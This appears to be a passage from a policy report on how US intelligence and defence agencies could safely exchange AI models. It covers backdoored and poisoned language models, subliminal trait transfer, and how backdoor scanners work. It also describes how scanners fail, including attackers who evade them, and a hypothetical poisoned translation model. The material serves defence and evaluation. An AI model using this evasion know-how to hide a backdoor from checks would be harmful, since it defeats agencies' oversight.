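Finding the trigger in advance is harder, particularly if the trigger is any text with a certain meaning rather than a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

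### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless to a reader, unlike a poisoned document, which a careful reader might notice. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

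Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model. It appeared when teacher and student shared a base model and mostly vanished otherwise. The numbers are therefore more likely to carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's weights than a code that any model could learn to read. Training on the numbers would then pull the weights of a nearly identical student toward the teacher's.

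The researchers used filters and controls to guard against the possibility that the word "cat", or something like it, remained in the data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adapts the same procedure. It discards every sequence that breaks strict formatting rules, trains each student on 10,000 of the rest, and uses numbers from a model without the trait as a control.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it uneven. Preferences for politicians seemed to pass more strongly than preferences for animals, and chess moves generally transmitted traits less well than numbers did. One model, Ministral, showed no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with adapters. If so, agencies would still have reason for concern, because they will probably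 use adapters more than other training methods.

Suppose the NSA and the FBI build on the same base model, and the NSA's translation model produces 100,000 translations to train an FBI model. Even if FBI linguists read and approved every translation, the FBI's model might still pick up some tendency of the NSA's model. These experiments measured simple preferences, so they do not establish that a backdoor would transfer the same way.

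The precaution takes little effort in any case. Whoever supplies generated data should record which model produced it and that model's base, so that a recipient can train a different base on the data. Using different bases conflicts with the rest of the exchange, however, since agencies need a common base model to swap adapters or train together.

### Scanning models for backdoors

ODNI's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem from 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models when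 clean models are available for comparison, and it performs much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful.

A related method called BAIT looks for a planted response instead of a trigger. It scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft then ran BAIT on models they had tampered with. It caught 43%, 77% and 92% of them in three model families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors easily become too closely fitted to the models they were developed on. An agency should therefore discount any detection rate that comes from a scanner's own developers.

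TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms, partly because clean models can have flaws that closely resemble backdoors. A model may learn a wrong shortcut on its own, such as that cows always stand on grass. An attacker who discovers such a "natural trojan" can exploit it much like a planted one. The distinction may not matter much to the FBI, since a translation model that reliably fails on a certain phrase is a problem whether or not someone planted the flaw.

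Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. It gets a model to repeat pieces of its training data, picks out recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

Other recent work examines the weights directly. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and produced a one-page list of the words the change affected most. A second language model read the list and a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was meant to do, then judged whether the update had any other effect that mattered for security. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tried to name a word in the backdoor's trigger, using several clean fine-tuned models to learn what normal weight changes look like.

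*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) trained a detector on 151 models, some of them tampered with, without any clean version for comparison. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combined several kinds of evidence into a verdict of "backdoored" or merely "suspicious".

| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Backdoors with one fixed response |
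| Bulut, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Model with only 270 million weights |
| Bulut, adapters | 0 of 48 | Not comparable | Change in the weights too hard to read |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test | Attackers who knew the method escaped |
| *Lazare, veni foras* | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | Tampered models came from three base models |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | All 17 clean models rated "suspicious" |

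Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still wrongly flag about 20% of clean models overall. Tanveer's scanner gave the fifth backdoored model its milder verdict, "suspicious", but it gave every clean model the same verdict, so that verdict did not help tell them apart.

Even a modest false-alarm rate is a burden when backdoors are rare. Suppose an exchange lists 1,000 models, five with backdoors. At Bulut's rates for full fine-tuning, a scan would find about four of the five and wrongly flag about 22 clean models. At the rates in *Lazare, veni foras*, it would probably find all five but also flag nearly a hundred clean ones. Someone would have to investigate every flagged model, and a supplying agency might resent the delay.

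### When scanners fail

Bulut's reviewer learned nothing about adapters from reading the weights, which is a serious gap because adapters are the easiest thing for agencies to exchange. It did much better with a short comparison of how the base model and the updated one responded to six ordinary tasks, none of which contained the trigger. It found 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models this way. The backdoor apparently left a slight trace in the model's word probabilities even when it was inactive. So the FBI should run a model as well as inspect its weights.

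Subtle changes are hard to detect by either method. Bulut's main backdoor made generated code send its requests to a different web address. When the backdoor changed only one character of the address, the reviewer reading the weights missed it in all 12 models. An equally small change in a translation, such as one digit of a telephone number, could ruin an investigation.

The choice of reviewer matters too. An open model that Bulut ran locally found none of the 47 backdoors, most of which the commercial model had caught. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a strong commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was also unreliable on its own. It correctly cleared 96 of 103 clean models but also cleared 47 of 114 edited ones.

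Microsoft's scanner depends on the model repeating a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this approach on a backdoor that reacts to a topic, an obsession with fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the topic.

Running the scanner on the NSA's translator could also reveal pieces of intercepted calls to whoever ran it. That person would need access to the same compartments as the training data, which rules out most of the FBI's security staff. And if the NSA has trained the translator to avoid memorisation, the scanner may have less to find.

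The most worrying failures come from attackers who know how a scanner works. Khilar built several such attackers, two of which reduced detection to zero. With one of those two, the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change. Bulut did not test such an attacker. The methods are public, and a foreign intelligence service capable of tampering with an agency's model is likely to read them.

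Khilar also reviews proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of network so well that no efficient test of the weights will find it. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom, and Khilar cites an argument that a defender with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that ordinary training can install. If that argument is right, the agencies have most to fear from people who can alter a finished model, such as an administrator at a supplier or at one of the agencies, and should guard the weights most closely after training ends.

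If the FBI finds a backdoor, it should not try to repair the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because traces may remain after any treatment. In Khilar's experiments, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight that the method had examined was restored to its original value. Discarding the model is safer. An adapter is easy to discard because the base model stays unchanged, provided nobody has merged the two.

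### Hashes, signatures and records

Since scanning is unreliable, the receiving agency also needs evidence of where a model came from and who has handled it. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI, CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends several ways to keep such evidence for data. Most of its advice also applies to models.

The basic tool is the hash, the fingerprint in the exchange's catalogue. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a code of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The FBI can calculate the hash of the file it received and compare it with the hash the NSA published.

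That comparison is reliable only if the FBI can trust its source for the NSA's hash, because somebody who replaced the file in transit could also have replaced a hash sent with it. A digital signature solves this problem. The NSA calculates the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A certificate from an authority that both agencies trust confirms that the public key belongs to the NSA. The guidance recommends types of signature that should withstand quantum computers. However, anyone who steals the secret key can sign as the NSA.

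The next item is a list of components, which software developers call a bill of materials. For the translator, it would give the exact base model, the adapter, the datasets and the training programs, each with its hash. If researchers discover a backdoor in a published base model, every agency can search its lists and find out within minutes which of its models are affected. The list has to be right. Official records can preserve mistakes, as happened when an FBI agent's error on a watch-list form put Rahinah Ibrahim on the no-fly list.

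Under the guidance, the original training dataset should have a signature, and each person who changes it should sign the revision. The changes go into a signed database where staff can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed. Keeping old entries conflicts with privacy rules that may require the NSA to delete information about Americans after five years, and the guidance acknowledges that some old material will have to be deleted. One solution is to delete a transcript but keep its hash and the record of who supplied it.

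The guidance also suggests that buyers require a formal certificate from anyone who supplies a dataset or a base model, stating that the training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate would not cover undiscovered poisoning, which is the kind a receiving agency most needs to worry about.

When the translator arrives, the FBI should check the signature before anyone opens the file, then confirm that the file format holds only numbers. It should compare the base model's hash with the hash of its own copy and scan the translator on an isolated machine. Only then would it have grounds to raise the model's integrity label under Biba's rules. In principle, the FBI could also repeat the training from the recorded inputs and check whether the weights match. It would need the intercepted calls, however, and rounding differences between chips often prevent two training runs from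 matching exactly.

A model can pass all these checks and still be unsafe to use. Suppose a contractor who corrects transcripts for the NSA adds a few hundred in which everything after a certain greeting is translated as small talk. The translation model trained on them learns the pattern. The NSA tests the model on ordinary calls, none of which contains the greeting, gets excellent results and signs the file.

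At the FBI, the hash matches and the signature is valid. The component list names the right base model, and the data records include the contractor's transcripts, each with a genuine signature. But when two smugglers use the greeting before arranging a delivery, the model gives the FBI a conversation about football. The signature correctly showed that the NSA had sent the file and that nobody had changed it since, but the model was still unreliable, just as Curveball's reports were false even though they came from German intelligence.

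The records become useful once a linguist listens to the call and notices the error. Investigators can then use the contractor's signature to find the false transcripts and everything else he changed. The data records show which models were trained on them, and the component lists show which agencies have since built on those models.

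## Trials and shared deployments so far

Three allied countries have exchanged AI models in field trials, and the three US nuclear weapons laboratories share both a commercial model and one they trained together. Most other publicly known experience comes from commercial models that many military and intelligence users share. The organisers of these projects have published few results, and the most detailed account of how agencies run a shared model comes from a lawsuit.

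### The AUKUS trials

AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its second part, Pillar II, covers technologies including AI. On 28 April 2023, officials from the three countries watched a trial at Upavon Airfield in England, where drones used AI to find and track military vehicles. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called the trial the first use of jointly developed AI on the partners' autonomous systems in a reconnaissance mission.

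According to Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS*, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory led the trial, and more than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part. The aircraft were British and Australian drones. The ground vehicles included British tanks, a hired self-propelled gun and an infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

Mixed teams trained joint models to recognise targets, tested them and operated the different drones. They then added new targets, retrained the models for other missions and shared the new versions. Some of the retraining happened while the drones were in the air, "at the edge", meaning on or near the aircraft instead of in a distant data centre.

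Upavon is a clear public example of national security bodies exchanging models in both directions. It showed that a model could run on another country's aircraft, which requires compatible software and an agreed file format. But it was easier than the NSA giving the FBI a translation model, because the teams had built the models together, so they probably knew what was in the training data, and because pictures of a hired gun are less sensitive than intercepted calls.

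Retraining a model in flight makes assurance harder because each round produces new weights. The file no longer matches its old fingerprint, and the existing test results are for the previous version. Someone then has to decide quickly whether the new version is good enough for another country's aircraft. The published accounts do not describe the tests or identify who made that decision.

They also give no figures for how many vehicles the models found, how often they raised false alarms, or how much retraining improved them, if at all. They don't cover how many transfers failed, whether the teams signed or encrypted the files, or whether anyone tried to jam the links or tamper with a model. The number of transfers would matter even if all of them succeeded, because after 20 transfers without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

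*AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* (2024), from the British government, describes a later trial at Project Convergence, a multinational military exercise hosted by the United States. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained the AI and loaded it onto the aircraft. This time a human operator used the drones to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground, so a misidentification could have done far more harm than in reconnaissance.

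British officials reported "significant improvements" since Upavon but published no measurements. They wrote that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", so they apparently did not consider it proven in August 2024. Commodore Rachel Singleton, who led the British side of the work, expected personnel from one country to use capabilities developed across all three. Those personnel would need to know how well another country's model had performed, but the public accounts contain only the organisers' general praise.

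### One machine for three laboratories

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move the machine, which scientists had used for open research since 2024, to a classified network where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia could use it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

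The three laboratories share one installation on Venado, a machine run by Los Alamos, so none of them has to send weights to another. But researchers at Livermore and Sandia have to send Los Alamos their questions and any documents they want the model to use.

That is easier for these laboratories than it would be for the NSA and the FBI. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, and they handle similar secrets. Even so, a Livermore researcher may work on something that colleagues at Los Alamos have no need to know about.

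Los Alamos did not explain in either announcement how OpenAI's weights reached the machine, whether laboratory staff can copy them, or who can read the query logs. It also did not mention fine-tuning on classified data or give figures on how well o3 handles weapons work.

A model on a classified network also goes out of date unless someone replaces it. OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.6 by July 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Los Alamos had installed o3 less than a year earlier and announced no schedule for replacing it.

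### A joint model from separate data

The same laboratories' federated pilot instead leaves the data in place and moves the weights. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia led the work for about a year and that the team now has a prototype. The team named it Chandler, after an Arizona city that it treats as a symbolic midpoint between the three sites. Siva Rajamanickam, the project's leader, said commercial language models often do poorly on questions about the laboratories' work because the specialised data are not available outside the laboratories.

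Each laboratory first put its data into a common format and opened a connection to the others. After every pass through the data, a program called NVFlare averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for the next pass. The training software also worked well on chips from both NVIDIA and AMD, which is encouraging for a wider exchange because agencies will rarely have identical computers.

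The executives who run the laboratories' computing programmes signed one memorandum of understanding that covers both data management and the transfer of weights. It lets the laboratories approve federated training in advance instead of reviewing every update. The NSA, the CIA and the FBI would find such an agreement harder to write, because they belong to different parts of the government and follow different privacy procedures.

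Sandia Lab News reports that the laboratories shared weights "without explicitly exchanging the datasets themselves", but updated weights can still leak training text. Chandler's sites exchanged weights only after a full pass through the data, which probably makes it harder to recover sentences from the weights. The finished model could still memorise secrets, and the team lists preventing this as future research.

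Researchers checked the quality of Chandler's output, but Sandia Lab News does not report accuracy figures, the model's size, a comparison with a model trained by one laboratory alone, or whether the pilot used classified data. Chandler is therefore weaker evidence that joint training improves a model than the experiment on four Department of Energy supercomputers, which has published error figures, but stronger evidence that three weapons laboratories can agree on the rules and connect their systems.

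| Arrangement | What moves between participants | Where the model runs | Performance figures in the public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS trials | Models and data | Partners' drones | None |
| Venado | Questions, documents and answers | One machine at Los Alamos | None |
| Chandler | Updated weights | Computers at all three laboratories | None |

### Shared military platforms

Many US military offices have hosted access to commercial models through shared platforms. One is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines imagery and other intelligence for commanders. Another is GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to chatbots from several companies for unclassified work.

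Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes two officials who use GenAI.mil. One had told staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The other said they could do as much in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to email or other software and did not let them build agents. That July, a GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors to build agents, so the limits may differ between users.

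The complaint describes a likely drawback of any hosted exchange. Each connection the host blocks removes a way for data to leak, but also something the model could do for its users. Two anonymous opinions are not enough to judge how well the platform works.

The May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies should give users on the Pentagon's classified networks a wider choice of models. The White House fact sheet that mentions the agreements does not name the companies or give the terms, so it is unclear from that document whether another agency, such as the CIA, could use a model under the Pentagon's agreement or would have to negotiate its own. Such terms can be hard for outsiders to obtain. The news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

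### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model approved to run on US classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to remove it. In the lawsuit that followed, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the government had obtained, used and tried to remove Claude (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

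US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War used special versions, called Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and on 26 February 2026 the company refused to drop the two restrictions.

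The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Department of War. In early March, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from sensitive systems.

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, immediately suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI platform. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. Because USAi is centralized, one decision quickly removed the models for every agency that relied on the platform.

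The order also caused confusion about work that Claude had only helped produce. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing such work. Agencies that exchange models could face the same question. If the NSA had used Claude to correct the transcripts used to train its translator, the FBI might not know whether it was allowed to keep the translator. A record of which models helped prepare the training data would at least identify the affected files.

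Replacing Claude on classified systems took months. In early March, the department's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days, which ran out at the start of September, although the court cases may have changed the timetable. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier.

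Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had reason to present the change as a success because he had written the memorandum that justified the designation. Vincent reports no test results that support his claims.

An agency with its own adapter would find it harder to switch models than a chatbot user would. If the NSA's translation tool were an adapter for Claude, the agency would have to train and test a new one for ChatGPT or Grok. It could reuse the transcripts and the test set, however, and so could any other agency allowed to hold them. Sharing data alongside adapters would therefore help agencies rebuild their tools if they lost access to the base model.

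Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Members of an exchange that depends on a common base model cannot simply diversify, but they could agree on two base models and maintain the most important adapters for both, at roughly twice the cost of training and testing.

### Control over a deployed model

The Department of War first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, after supplying the model, it cannot see the department's questions, change the weights or turn the model off. The government did not rebut this evidence. The contract forbade two uses of the model, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those limits.

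A deployed Claude model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before they approve it for operations. Faced with this evidence, the government dropped its claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

An agency that gave another agency a copy of its model would probably have as little control as Anthropic did. The receiving agency would have to trust each new version or keep a model that was slowly going out of date.

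The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered this problem when it reviewed the designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin was less persuaded, observing that the government had not explained why testing each new model before use would fail to reveal hidden biases. Experiments with backdoors suggest that such testing could fail, but the same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

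In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this. An exchange between agencies must identify exact versions because two agencies can both use Claude but have models that behave differently, so one agency's test results may not apply to the other's model.

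### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA, part of the Department of War, used an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was abandoning Claude. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA used versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

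Breaking Defense links this exception to the waivers in the White House memorandum on AI. The exception meant that two parts of one department had different permissions for the same supplier's products. If the NSA had built a tool on Mythos, it might have been unable to share the tool with military units on the same classified network.

The NSA's access also proved fragile. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its most advanced models. An official told Axios that the government wanted to keep the technology restricted until it had strengthened its own national security systems. To comply, Anthropic cut off access to Mythos 5 and its general-purpose version, Fable 5.

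Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One source said some analysts had been told they would lose access, and another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The teams that test network defences by attacking them reportedly lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

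Government agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also temporarily lost access to the models, according to *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate*, a report on a small trade site. By late June, approved "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, GovConWire reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had affected the NSA.

Trump signed the memorandum on AI a week before the Commerce Department's letter. The memorandum's clause against companies disabling models that personnel depend on would not have helped the NSA, because the government's own decision caused the interruption.

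It is not publicly known whether the NSA used Mythos 5 on Anthropic's computers or had its own copy. Defense One notes that "access" could mean either, or permission to use a model for security tests. A copy would have kept running after Anthropic closed its service, but the NSA might still have lost the authority to use it. The rule on domestic transfers could also affect exchanges, which consist mainly of such transfers. It is unclear whether the NSA would have needed a licence to pass a copy to another agency.

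### The present legal position

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. The older law, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the designation under this law was unlawful. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

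The other designation falls under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit may review it. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. The Act covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

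Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly limits how customers use its product. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right about the incentives, the ruling makes companies less likely to refuse the government's terms, but may also make some reluctant to supply the Pentagon at all.

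On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

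For now, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the President's order to civilian agencies. The FBI could therefore probably run a translator built on Claude that most of the department could not. Even if Anthropic wins, no agency would have to use Claude again, because Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

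## Testing another agency's model

The organisers of the AUKUS trials and the shared deployments published almost no test results. A receiving agency needs test results before it can rely on a model, and would rather use the supplying agency's than run its own tests. It can reuse some of them. If the NSA has checked that its translator's file contains no program code, the FBI will get the same result if it checks the same file. But if the NSA has measured the translator's accuracy, the result applies only to recordings like those in the test.

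### Approving a computer and approving a model

Accreditation is an agency's formal decision that its staff may use a system or model for a stated purpose. For computer systems, this is usually called authorisation. Under ODNI's October 2024 directive *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* (ICD 503), one person assesses a system's security and privacy controls, then a different person, a senior official, authorises the system by accepting a defined level of risk from running it in a specific environment.

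Reciprocity means accepting another agency's assessment or authorisation without repeating the work. ICD 503 directs intelligence agencies to accept each other's assessments as far as practical, and to retest only if their own authorising official considers it necessary. They should still test any configuration differences that the new environment introduces. The directive's reasoning is that on connected networks, a risk that one agency accepts is "effectively accepted" by all.

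Accepting another agency's assessment under reciprocity does not give an agency the right to the underlying data. The FBI, for example, could accept the NSA's assessment of the translation software and still have no right to the intercepted calls used to train the model.

An authorisation also does not establish that the translator is accurate. The computer could be secure and the model could still translate "don't come on Friday" as "come on Friday". The FBI therefore needs two approvals, one for the computer system and one for using this model in a particular job. ODNI's directive on AI already requires each receiving agency to have its own process for the second approval.

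The ratings used for computer systems can also mislead. ICD 503 requires a more senior official to approve a system if a security or privacy breach could cause severe harm. A translation model trained on public broadcasts might get a low rating because a breach would reveal little, even if a wrong translation could put an innocent person in jail.

### The same detector in two agencies

Suppose one agency has built a detector that looks for missile launchers in satellite images. It flags 95% of the images that contain a launcher and wrongly flags 1% of all the others. The agency uses it on known military bases, where 10% of images contain a launcher. A second agency wants to search open country, where only 0.1% do. If each agency runs 100,000 images through the detector, the results are:

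| | Military bases | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a launcher | 10,000 | 100 |
| Launchers correctly flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Images without a launcher | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| Images wrongly flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 9% |

In general, if the detector finds a share s of targets and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, and a share p of images contain a target, then:

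share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The second agency cannot adopt the first agency's 91%, even though both use the same model. The supplying agency should therefore publish s and f separately, so that a receiving agency can use its own p.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on how the alarms are used. An analyst who spends a minute on each image would need 1,667 hours to check all 100,000, but only about 18 hours to check the 1,094 alarms, and would still find 95 of the 100 launchers. The same detector would be dangerous if its alarms went straight to a commander, because about ten in eleven would be false.

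For 91% of its alarms to be correct, the second agency would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 images without a launcher to about 1 in 11,000. It could set the detector to flag only the images it scores highest, but the detector would then miss more launchers. To confirm such a low rate, the agency would also have to test the detector on about 33,000 images without a launcher and get no false alarms.

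The detector's sensitivity (s) and false positive rate (f) can also change from one agency to another. Open country, for example, may contain grain silos and timber lorries that look like launchers from above. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of images without launchers instead of 1%, only about 3% of its alarms will be correct.

The second agency can measure f fairly easily, because almost any image it picks at random has no launcher. Measuring s is harder, because the agency would have to search about 100,000 images to find 100 launchers. Borrowing the first agency's launcher images would help if they resemble the second agency's own images. Even if the model found 95 of 100 launchers, the true value of s could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

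### Other reasons test results fail to transfer

The most obvious problem is that agencies use different sensors and work with different languages. A detector that works on clear daylight photographs may fail on radar images or snowy scenes. The NSA's translation model may do well on telephone calls but badly on recordings from a hidden microphone in a noisy café, or on a neighbouring dialect.

Different instructions can also change a model's answers. If the NSA asks for a literal translation and the FBI asks for a one-line summary, the summary could omit a speaker's "maybe". Connected tools add more errors. Suppose the FBI feeds each translation into a program that extracts names and dates, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps will be right only about 90% of the time. The FBI should test the model together with the instructions and tools its staff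 will use.

Test results for a model do not apply to versions that are fine-tuned later. An FBI version trained further on calls about smuggling might improve on that subject and get worse at medical vocabulary. The FBI could check by rerunning the NSA's original test set, so agencies have a good reason to exchange test data along with models.

A model's accuracy can also decline even if its weights haven't changed, for example when speakers adopt new slang or an army repaints its vehicles. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) calls a decline in reliability over time "model drift".

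A test result can be wrong even for the supplying agency if test data have leaked into the training data. Suppose 300 of the NSA's 1,000 test sentences were also in the training set, and the translator gets 98% of those right but only 80% of the rest. The NSA would report 85.4%, while the FBI would get about 80% on similar new calls. Joint training makes such leaks more likely, because one agency's test call may be in another agency's training data under a different file name. A receiving agency can protect itself by keeping its own test set and never sharing it.

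### Which tests to reuse

| Supplying agency's evidence | What the receiving agency should do |
|---|---|
| Security assessment of the computer system | Reuse it and test differences in configuration |
| Hash, signature and file format | Check again on arrival, which takes minutes |
| Tests for leaks of training data | Reuse for the identical version, and ask for new tests when a better attack appears |
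| Scan for backdoors | Repeat where security rules allow, since scanners miss some backdoors |
| Accuracy on a general test set | Reuse for the identical version and settings |
| Accuracy in the intended job | Repeat on local data |
| Share of alarms that are right | Recalculate from the local share of targets, then check on a sample |
| Legal and privacy review | Repeat, because the agencies' powers and procedures differ |

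Even partial reuse would save a lot of work. Suppose a full evaluation takes four weeks, three of them spent on tests whose results any agency could reuse. Ten agencies working separately would spend 40 weeks of work on every version. If the supplying agency ran the reusable tests once and each agency then spent one week on local tests, the total would be 13 weeks.

### Standards and pilots so far

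Congress has ordered common testing standards for the intelligence agencies (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer chosen by the DNI, must set standards "in proportion to risk", with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object detection. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they acquire it.

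A common benchmark would let the FBI compare the NSA's translator with a commercial one. But it would probably cover widely spoken languages, so the FBI would learn little about how well either one translates a rare dialect. Section 6603 sets no deadline for the standards.

The section also applies only to the intelligence community. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1533 of the same act requires a Pentagon team to develop a separate framework with performance standards and testing procedures. The NSA belongs to both the intelligence community and the Department of War, so it could face two sets of rules. The common testing methods that the White House memorandum ordered could reconcile the two sets.

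In September 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, began a pilot to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence (GEOINT). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the pilot, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), aimed to set a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable computer vision models are.

As NGA (2024) describes it, accreditation evaluates the methods that a programme uses to develop and test its models. This could help an exchange, because a receiving agency that trusts NGA's methods doesn't need to examine the design of every test. But careful methods do not guarantee that a launcher detector will work on another agency's images. NGA supplies its models to the military through two platforms and has made sure that they can run on others, but this software compatibility does not show how accurate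 the models will be.

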